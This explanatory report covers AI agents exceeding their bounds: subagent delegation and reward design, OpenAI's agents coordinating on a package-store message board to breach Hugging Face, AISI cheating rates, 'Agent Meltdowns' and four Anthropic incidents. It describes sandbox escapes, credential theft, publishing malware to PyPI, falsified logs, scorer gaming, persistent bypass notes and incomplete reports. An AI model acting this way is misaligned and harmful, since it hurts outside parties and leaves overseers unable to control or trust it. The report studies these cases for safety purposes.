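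In May 2026, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, launched subagents only when someone explicitly asked for them, according to Vaughan's *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation* (2026), whereas Claude Code also delegates on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives default limits of six open agent threads and one layer of subagents. According to HexDocs' *Subagents*, which documents a third-party toolkit for Codex, developers set the maximum number and depth of subagents in the settings, but have to use the prompt to influence whether an agent delegates and how many subagents it launches.

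Orchestrators also no longer have to wait for their subagents. In Claude Code, subagents run in the background by default while the main agent keeps working. A background subagent can leave a command running after its turn ends, much as Ash left its file-watching programs running in *Agents of Chaos*. Claude Code notifies the subagent when the command finishes, so a command that never finishes triggers no such notification. Claude Code's documentation describes what the software permits but doesn't show how often subagents leave unneeded commands running.

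In Claude Code, sending a message to a stopped subagent normally restarts it. If the client stopped the subagent, however, the software rejects the orchestrator's message and reports that the client cancelled the subagent.

### Training a model to delegate

Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to teach Kimi K2.5 to delegate to subagents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that, among the commercial systems it reviewed, only K2.5 came with a public account of how the developer trained the orchestrator. It is therefore unclear how far other companies train their models in the same way. The paper also reports that K2.5 could coordinate up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps, and its successor, K2.6, up to 300 subagents over 4,000 steps.

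K2.5's training updated only the orchestrator. The subagents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the training software treated their reports like the result of any other action. The Kimi Team did this because the score for a final answer is a poor measure of how well each agent did. The answer can be right even if one subagent failed, or wrong even if most of them did well.

The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

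reward = w₁ × r_parallel + w₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for launching subagents, because training can otherwise get stuck on using one agent for everything. But the orchestrator can collect this reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the team added r_finish, which rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. Over the course of training, the team reduced the weights w₁ and w₂ to zero, so that by the end only the final result counted.

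For part of its training, the model was rewarded simply for launching other agents. The amount of parallel work kept rising as training went on, according to Moonshot AI's blog post *Kimi K2.5*. Since the reward was shrinking over the same period, the rise suggests that launching subagents also helped the model complete its tasks and was not only a habit left over from the reward.

The Kimi Team deliberately chose tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within a fixed number of steps, such as searching many independent sources and downloading large numbers of files. The team did not prompt the model to divide the work. The tasks made extra resources useful, because one agent had a low chance of success and subagents could raise it considerably.

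The team also limited how long each episode could take. It measured this in "critical steps":

critical steps = the sum, over all stages of the episode, of (the orchestrator's steps + the steps of the longest-running subagent)

If an orchestrator takes one step to launch 10 subagents and each of them takes 20 steps, the total is 201 steps, but only 21 are critical. Launching 50 subagents instead raises the total to 1,001 and leaves the critical steps at 21. The Kimi Team points out that extra subagents bring little benefit under this measure unless they shorten the longest run. However, they also don't count against the limit on critical steps.

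Drexler claims that optimisation means minimising resource consumption, but doesn't specify which resource. The limit here constrains time but not total compute, and saving one can mean using more of the other. An orchestrator trained this way has a reason to launch more subagents whenever that finishes the job sooner, even if the total computation is much greater.

Delegation clearly improved K2.5's results:

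| Test | One agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test of large parallel jobs | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the system with subagents also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Part of its improvement on BrowseComp probably came from having more room in the context windows. A single K2.5 agent scored 74.9% on BrowseComp when the harness cleared its history each time it grew too long. That was only 3.5 percentage points below the system with subagents.

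In the BrowseComp tests, the orchestrator could take at most 15 steps itself, while each subagent it launched could take up to 100. By launching 10 subagents, it could add up to 1,000 steps of work.

### Why a limit on each agent doesn't limit the total

Nesting makes this effect much larger. Suppose an orchestrator launches five subagents, each of those launches five more, and each of those launches five more. That makes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. If each agent can use 100,000 tokens, the whole job can use 15.6 million without any agent exceeding its limit. About 80% of those tokens go to the bottom layer, which is furthest from the client.

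In general, if each agent launches b others and there are d layers of subagents, the number of agents is (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1). The total therefore grows very quickly with both numbers:

| Layers of subagents | Five launches per agent | Ten launches per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 agents, 0.6 million tokens | 11 agents, 1.1 million tokens |
| 2 | 31 agents, 3.1 million tokens | 111 agents, 11.1 million tokens |
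| 3 | 156 agents, 15.6 million tokens | 1,111 agents, 111.1 million tokens |

Claude Code allows three layers of subagents by default. Its limit of 20 subagents at once would stop 155 from running together, but they could still run in turn. If each works for ten minutes, a session can get through 120 an hour and 1,200 in ten hours. At 100,000 tokens each, those 1,200 would use 120 million tokens. A limit on how many agents run at once therefore becomes less useful the longer the episode lasts. The subagents' requests also count towards the client's overall usage limits with Anthropic, which the job may eventually reach.

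A single budget that the agents divide at each launch caps their total token use. Suppose the orchestrator starts with a million tokens, keeps half and splits the rest equally among five subagents. Each of them gets 100,000 and does the same, so the agents in the next layer get 10,000 each and those in the bottom layer get 1,000. The total is still a million, however many agents there are. An agent with 1,000 tokens can barely read its brief, so there is little point in nesting this deeply.

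Dividing the budget also changes the orchestrator's incentives. It can no longer get more compute by launching subagents, as it could if each came with its own 100,000 tokens. A subagent's tokens now come out of the orchestrator's share, so launching one helps only if the subagent will use them better than the orchestrator would.

Sharing a permission, unlike sharing a budget, doesn't use it up. If an orchestrator passes an administrator's password to five subagents, all six agents can use the account. A budget doesn't limit that access, so someone has to decide separately what each subagent may do.

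### Services that employ other services

In Drexler's model, a service is often also a client that uses narrower services for parts of its task. He compares this with companies, where there would be little benefit in merging the daily work of chemists, accountants and engineers. He also describes delegation within a translation system, where a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. This design can make a system's capacity 100 to 1,000 times larger with little extra computing.

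On this view, a subagent that searches logs is another narrow service, and launching it doesn't breach the bounded-resource condition. Delegation could even make the condition easier to meet, because the subagent has a smaller task than the orchestrator, runs for less time, and can work with fewer tools. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* cites the growing use of orchestration as a sign that AI is developing in the direction Drexler expected. It describes large projects as sets of bounded tasks that specialised systems carry out "with defined authority and resources".

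The main objection is that the agent launching the subagents also defines their tasks. In Drexler's account, competing AI systems propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other AI systems, and specialised systems carry out the parts within fixed budgets. When a coding agent delegates on its own initiative, the same model draws up the plan, chooses it, decides how many subagents to launch and writes their instructions. The client who approved the job may never learn that it took 156 agents.

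A user who pays a fixed price for a task has little reason to care how many subagents the agent launches, but one who pays by usage has a very good reason. Both would want to know which subagents have access to their systems.

Delegation also blurs a distinction Drexler relies on, between providing services and developing new capabilities. He writes that service providers "need not seek to expand their capabilities", because other services do that. An orchestrator that creates a new kind of specialist halfway through a task is doing some of both. A defender of Drexler could reply that the specialist usually runs on an existing model with new instructions, so nobody has developed a new capability. That seems right about the model. But the orchestrator itself decided to create the specialist, and it can now get more done than it could at the start of the episode.

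The objection is weakest when the client has set a total for the whole job, as in the ten-day Salesforce project, which had a single cap on GPU time. Under such a cap, the orchestrator only decides how to use what the client has already granted. Without one, the job as a whole may have no limit even if each subagent does. If Anthropic's 2025 results are a guide, the orchestrator will often get a better result by using more resources.

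A total budget still wouldn't stop an agent from launching another agent to get around a restriction, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it arranged automatic approval for a second agent's requests. It gained freedom from human review, which a token budget doesn't measure.

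## Agents recruiting other agents: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got help from agents they hadn't launched, unlike an orchestrator, which launches its own subagents and writes their instructions. OpenAI's researchers had started thousands of agents separately, each with its own task. Some of these agents discovered the others, exchanged messages with them and drew them into joint projects. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to.

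Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that people in the AI industry soon wanted to know more, including whether a top-level agent had known what its subagents were doing. Two reports published on 26 August describe a less centralised group of peer agents, some of which took on coordinating others. One is OpenAI's technical account of the incident. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

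### A security test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw. To pass, the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

OpenAI began launching the agents on 7 July. There were tens of thousands of them, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI meant each agent to work in a sandbox, with no internet access and no contact with the others. But the agents needed to install software, so they could all use the same internal package store, a server that supplies copies of software.

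OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw in the target program was real but gave no way to reach the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that this applies to 30% to 40% of the target programs, according to METR. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents with these tasks had an especially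 clear reason to look for outside resources, and many had days to do so.

### Warnings in May and June

Agents at OpenAI had been contacting each other for almost two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It left a note in the package store asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes, and over time they added their own.

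Most clients would want a stuck agent to ask for a missing file, but this agent asked other agents, which had no authority to provide it. In a training run, there may have been no person to ask.

By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store, partly by using information from the notes. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. A security alert the next day led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the store to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed.

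OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and restarted its security tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage weren't aware of the message board or its significance. The company accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. METR didn't investigate the events in training, so this part relies on OpenAI's account.

### How the message board grew

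Agents were leaving each other messages again by 8 July, about a day after the restart. That evening, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help in a part of the store that other agents could see. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, because OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was right. But some of them had read the benchmark's research paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool that check, which OpenAI wasn't running. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that none of this activity improved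 the agents' scores.

These agents already had everything they needed to pass, but acted as though they didn't. An agent can therefore seek more resources because it underestimates its chances of succeeding with what it has.

The most prominent coordinator called itself PHASEONE, after its task. It had notes from an earlier agent with the same task and a much larger budget than that agent. PHASEONE divided the research into projects and assigned agents to them, and those agents often delegated parts of the work to others. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen runs and found that nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. PHASEONE was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face.

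Recruiting an agent differs from launching one because the recruited agent already has a task. OpenAI was paying for each agent to attempt its own ExploitGym task, so an agent that left its task to help another diverted compute from its assigned purpose. The total bill need not have changed, but an agent with a small budget could benefit from far more work than its budget covered.

### Helping at a cost

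Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. PHASEONE appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run dangerous experiments on their own systems. One agent agreed to try something that might crash its machine and promised to share the result. It never reported back, and its transcript ends soon after the experiment.

Self-interest explains part of this. Many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them because they had already seen the flag, so they thought they had little to lose. Another agent removed a risky experiment minutes before submitting its work because it had decided that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit. But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR didn't notice any agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

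OpenAI adds that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This behavior is a problem for the incentive reading of the bounded-resource condition, which assumes that a service values only its own task. An agent that has taken on a group's goals can have reasons beyond its original task to acquire resources.

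### What the agents gained

On 9 July, agents took over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it for easier access to the internet. On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed online and posted them on the board. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They did this by combining exposed credentials with previously unknown software flaws. Some agents falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

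The gains covered several kinds of resource:

| Resource | What the agents obtained |
|---|---|
| Network access | The internet, and later Hugging Face's private network |
| Credentials | Hugging Face users' credentials, then the company's own keys for its cloud, code and messaging systems |
| Machines | The sandbox rented from Modal, and the ability to run code on 41 Hugging Face servers |
| Other agents' work | About 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack |

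The attack slowed early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR doesn't know. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster, and a security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced this the next day. It reports that the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

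Some resources that agents acquired remained usable after their time-limited runs ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access.

### Why agents joined

The attack on Hugging Face was a case of overreach, because the agents generally knew that OpenAI hadn't assigned it to them. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", meaning the program in its ExploitGym task. In the transcripts that METR checked for this, agents often acknowledged that the behaviour was unintended, and METR found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the task.

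Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents that were already established on the board before the attack quickly joined in. METR had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or transcripts of earlier attempts | 89 |
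| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Most of these agents were looking for something to help with their current tasks, but the connection was often vague. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers was looking for records of other agents' attempts, and reasoned that even failed ones might contain new ideas.

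The other agents' participation also weakened objections. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although the peer had no authority to approve it.

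A few agents looked at the board, called the activity unethical and left. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using the stolen credentials. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent obeyed. These agents had real ethical limits, but the limits were poorly matched to the harm, since the agents objected to a polite email while generally taking part in a much more serious intrusion.

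METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no obvious way to report and didn't look for one.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its models normally learn to collaborate through an official tool for delegating work. The company believes that this behavior spread to situations where the tool wasn't available. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised ways to communicate, and training then reinforced doing so.

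OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, had risen sharply. The model had also been in training while the original message board was operating, so its agents may have been well prepared to create another.

Training had rewarded agents for getting around limits too. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a test website, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and used that control to change the time. OpenAI reports that the model received a positive reward in cases like this, which made similar behaviour more likely.

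Longer runs increased the risk. OpenAI varied how much reasoning agents could use, and those allowed more were more likely to find the message board and take part. This fits the idea that long episodes bring more opportunities and more failures.

It is hard to say how much training contributed to the attack. OpenAI searched its records for behaviour it already knew about, and METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose. The lack of safeguards also mattered a great deal. OpenAI later found that running ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that the monitoring of agents' reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

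### Where the reports differ

OpenAI and METR disagree mainly about the agents' motives. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they cared more about learning how the scorer worked. In its sample of 100 agents, this was the primary motive for about 60%, while finding solutions or transcripts was the primary motive for about 30%. OpenAI's shorter account is closer to METR's view, since it acknowledges that many agents kept going after they had the flag because of their beliefs about the scorer. On either account, the agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and neither report describes a plan to gain lasting power.

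The figures for impossible tasks may be compatible. OpenAI's 22% is the share of tasks that no model had solved, while the creators' 30% to 40% is the share of programs that agents can't exploit through the intended flaw. OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent got it, so models could have passed some tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way.

The reports also differ on how many Hugging Face credentials the agents first found. METR gives two and OpenAI gives 14, apparently for the same discovery. METR found small-scale falsification of records in about 7% of its transcripts, whereas OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use.

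METR's team had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model some of the attackers had run on. METR found that these reviewing agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, so the counts of motives are rough.

OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 excerpts, and removed the sizes of the agents' budgets and some context on how the research model was trained and used. METR states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. But the missing budgets matter for the bounded-resource condition, because without them outsiders cannot calculate how much extra work an agent gained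 by recruiting others.

### Is collusion easily disrupted?

Drexler devotes a chapter of his 2019 report to whether advanced AI systems would collude against the people using them. He concludes that collusion is fragile and that developers can easily disrupt it. For example, a client might ask five AI systems, built by different companies, whether a program is safe. To get a dangerous program approved, all five would have to give the same false answer without knowing what the others would say, since one honest answer would expose the rest.

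The argument depends on the conditions. Joint deception becomes harder as the number of systems grows, and as they differ more in their knowledge, abilities and aims. Keeping them isolated makes it harder still. The agents at OpenAI met only one of these conditions:

| Condition | Makes collusion harder | Makes collusion easier | Agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Many systems | Few systems | About 1,200 on the board |
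| Similarity | Different models and knowledge | Copies of the same model | About 95% of the attackers ran on one model |
| Communication | Isolation | A shared channel | A message board open to all of them |
| Aims | Conflicting aims | A common aim | Getting past the same scorer |

None of the 700 attackers alerted a person. If each had independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none would was 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.09%. Copies of one model are likely to make similar choices in similar situations, so 700 of them provide much less protection than 700 systems that differ. Additional agents also made the board more useful, because each brought its own budget and discoveries.

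The agents had different tasks, but their aims didn't conflict. They all believed that the same scorer was an obstacle, so a way to fool it would help all of them. One agent's success also didn't lower another's score, so they had little reason to compete.

A defender of Drexler can reply that the incident doesn't refute him because the isolation and diversity he calls for were missing. Moreover, his chapter is about "oracles", Bostrom's term for AI systems that answer questions and aren't agents, as Drexler's later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* explains. An oracle that can only return an answer to its client can't leave messages in a package store. The agents also often cooperated clumsily, even under favourable conditions. They impersonated each other by accident and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections.

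This reply is right about the argument as Drexler states it, but it makes the conclusion less reassuring for agents with shell access. OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents, but they got around the barriers. Erasing their first message board disrupted their cooperation, but they had a new one about a day after the tests resumed. Diversity isn't automatic either, because the simplest way to run thousands of agents is to copy one model. Developers who want to rely on Drexler's argument have to deliberately provide both isolation and diversity, and keep checking that they hold.

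They could also make it easier for an agent to refuse to go along with other agents. In the example of the five systems, the honest one is already answering a client. The agents that objected to the attack had no obvious person to tell, and most had peers urging them to continue. OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and to train them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

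## How often agents exceed their bounds in tests, and whether they know it

Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack show what agents can do, but estimating how often they exceed their bounds also requires counting the runs in which nothing went wrong. Figures from 2026 range from less than one run in a million to more than four in five, mostly because researchers counted different things and put agents in very different situations.

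### Cheating on security tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured how often they cheat without being prompted to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope to reach the goal by a route the task shouldn't permit. In the tests, an agent has to hack into a simulated system and find a flag, as in ExploitGym. It may attack the target but not, for example, the computer it is running on.

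Another language model read each run and looked for cheating. All five models attempted it in some of their 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. It found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

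Only some of the cheating counted in the overall rates was resource acquisition. An agent that breaks into a system other than its target gains access nobody gave it, while one that searches the web for a published solution uses access it already had.

The rates also depend on how cheating is defined. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as solving a task in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure. An agent that attacks the scoring software, fails, and then finds the flag by the intended route has cheated by AISI's definition but probably not by NIST's.

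AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. They didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often presented a prohibited action as permitted, which may have been a misunderstanding. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. The clearest cases of overreach are some runs in which a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would count as cheating and then took it anyway.

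In the most extreme case, AISI had misconfigured a task, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside internet service, and used it to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### What agents do when an ordinary task goes wrong

Hacking tests invite aggressive behaviour, so their results may not apply to office work. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary requests, such as summarising a file or analysing data on a web page. They simulated a common fault in each task and recorded how the agent tried to recover. They tested eight models in four harnesses, using GPT-5 for most runs, and added a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8. They defined a "meltdown" as any unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to the fault, in one of 13 categories. A language model classified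 the behaviours, and it chose the same category as human experts for 96.5% of a sample of 260.

Of 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (65%) included at least one meltdown of medium or high severity. In 406 successful runs of the same tasks without a fault, the classifier found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. The difference is good evidence that the faults caused the behaviour.

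The type of fault made a large difference. These figures leave out the pilot:

| Fault | Runs | Runs with a meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| A website limits the number of requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| A protected file requires administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
| A file is missing | 180 | 80.6% |
| The system denies permission to read a file | 180 | 80.0% |
| A web page is missing | 840 | 69.5% |
| A web page lacks some of the requested details | 180 | 14.4% |
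| A program needs a component that doesn't exist | 180 | 10.6% |

The last two rates are probably low because the agent could still give a useful answer. In the task with the missing component, the user asked whether one step of a program had run, so "no, and here is the error" fully answered the question. In the task with missing details, the agent could report the rest of the page. With the other faults, an honest agent had to admit that it had failed. This pattern fits the prediction that agents have more reason to overreach when stopping counts as failure.

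Many meltdowns were not resource acquisition either. The categories include false claims in the final report and advising the user to weaken a security setting. The category closest to resource acquisition is privilege escalation, in which an agent plans or tries to use higher permissions. Agents running on GPT-5 did this 44 times in 72 runs with the protected file, and 22 times in 72 runs with the denied permission.

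Some of those cases are debatable. In the task with the denied permission, the user had asked for the file's contents, and the computer granted administrator rights without a password. Some users would have been happy for the agent to use those rights, while others would have wanted it to ask first. The agents' reporting is harder to defend, because their final reports omitted 41% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours they successfully carried out.

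In one pilot run, an agent gained a workaround that could outlast its task. A user asked Opus 4.8 to analyse a nonexistent dataset at a web address that returned an error. The agent worked out that something on its network was blocking the site, saved a note about this, and stopped. But Jha and colleagues had switched on a mode that keeps the agent working until it reaches its goal, so it resumed. It got around the block and saved instructions for doing so in memory files that later sessions could read. Its final report mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions. Jha and colleagues didn't test whether a later session would use them.

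### A check of training tasks

Anthropic's power-seeking evaluation for Mythos Preview examined the model's training tasks, rather than its behaviour, for any that rewarded gathering resources or influence. An early version of Mythos Preview scored each task out of 100, and no score was above 18.

This check can't measure how often the trained model acquires resources. It is also somewhat circular, since a version of the model was judging its own training. Anthropic used a scoring rubric because it knew of no precise definition of a "narrow" task that it could apply directly. The lack of a definition is also a problem for Drexler, because his argument depends on developers being able to tell bounded tasks from unbounded ones.

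### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar cases. It found three in July 2026 and a fourth in August. In each one, an agent had to find a flag inside a fictional company's systems, in a test built by Irregular. Anthropic told the agent in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet available. Anthropic also didn't specify in the prompts which systems were off limits. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

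In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a piece of software that nobody had yet published. The model decided to publish a malicious program under that name on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried to pay for a number with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service that didn't need a number, opened the PyPI account and published the program. Fifteen real systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

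Mythos 5's search for money is easier to explain than the one in the ROME incident, where nobody could say what the coins were for. Mythos 5 needed money to get a phone number, and it needed the phone number to get an email address. Getting each of these was a step toward finishing a task with a definite end.

The other three incidents began when agents couldn't make progress on their assigned targets:

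- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test environment shut it down after 24 hours. It looked for the target elsewhere, decided that the internet was a sealed replica, and broke into a real company's system. It stopped when it recognised the company.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. In the worst of them, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
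- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into a machine belonging to somebody else.

### Did the models know?

Anthropic at first said that the models did not know they were exceeding their bounds. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. Anthropic argued that the models had attacked real systems believing that those systems were part of the exercise. The evidence was largely the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5, for instance, wrote early on that publishing its program on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because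 the computers correctly gave the year as 2026.

In September, Anthropic revised this judgement and accepted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, in which it keeps working on the task even when this could cause harm.

For Mythos 5, the strongest evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the history. The copies judged 79% of these results to be from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

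Anthropic also edited the latest results to look more realistic, then replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan. The model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, as before. It gave up its original route only when the results included an explicit statement that it was on the public internet. Even then, it searched for a simulated way to publish the program in 22% of replays.

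Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but this barely changed what it did. In a person, this would look like wilful blindness. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being misleading. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave weak signs of doubts that the model hadn't written down, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It assumed that it was authorised to access the company's system and never checked. When Anthropic paused its run at various points and asked, 89% of the time it said that the company was real, and 75% of the time it said that it was authorised to access the system. When Anthropic then asked who had given that authorisation, the model said every time that it didn't have permission. More evidence that the company was real hardly affected its behaviour. But adding a notice that prohibited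 access cut the rate at which it interacted with the company's systems from 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

Luck seems to have played a part in the internal research model stopping by itself, which had made it look like the most reassuring case in July. When Anthropic replayed the run from the same moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When Anthropic added an approved way to stop, a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

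METR is independently investigating all four incidents, under an agreement that gives it access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### Re-enacting the incidents

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In one, the agent again had to find a flag, but the only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as inventing an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. In another set of tests, the agent had ordinary programming and data jobs that it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

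| Model | Severely harmful action while seeking a flag | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst performer in both tests, but by its own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. The newest models did much better on the sandbox test, but no better than several older models in the search for a flag.

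The 82% figure doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 causes harm in normal use, because another AI model ran the simulation and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, and acting honestly always meant failing. Every model that did something severely harmful had also correctly concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The same difficulty applies to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), for which AISI tested eight models with simulated responses from the internet. A model that behaves badly because it has recognised a simulation might behave well in reality. But Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion on the real internet, so this explanation is reassuring only to the extent that a model can tell simulation from reality.

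Training may have encouraged that conclusion, because many training tasks use imitation websites, where assuming that nothing is real is usually correct. In one training episode, Mythos 5 recognised that paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card could be financial misuse, then went ahead because it was in a sandbox "anyway". Such episodes made up about 0.025% of the total and became less common as training went on. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause.

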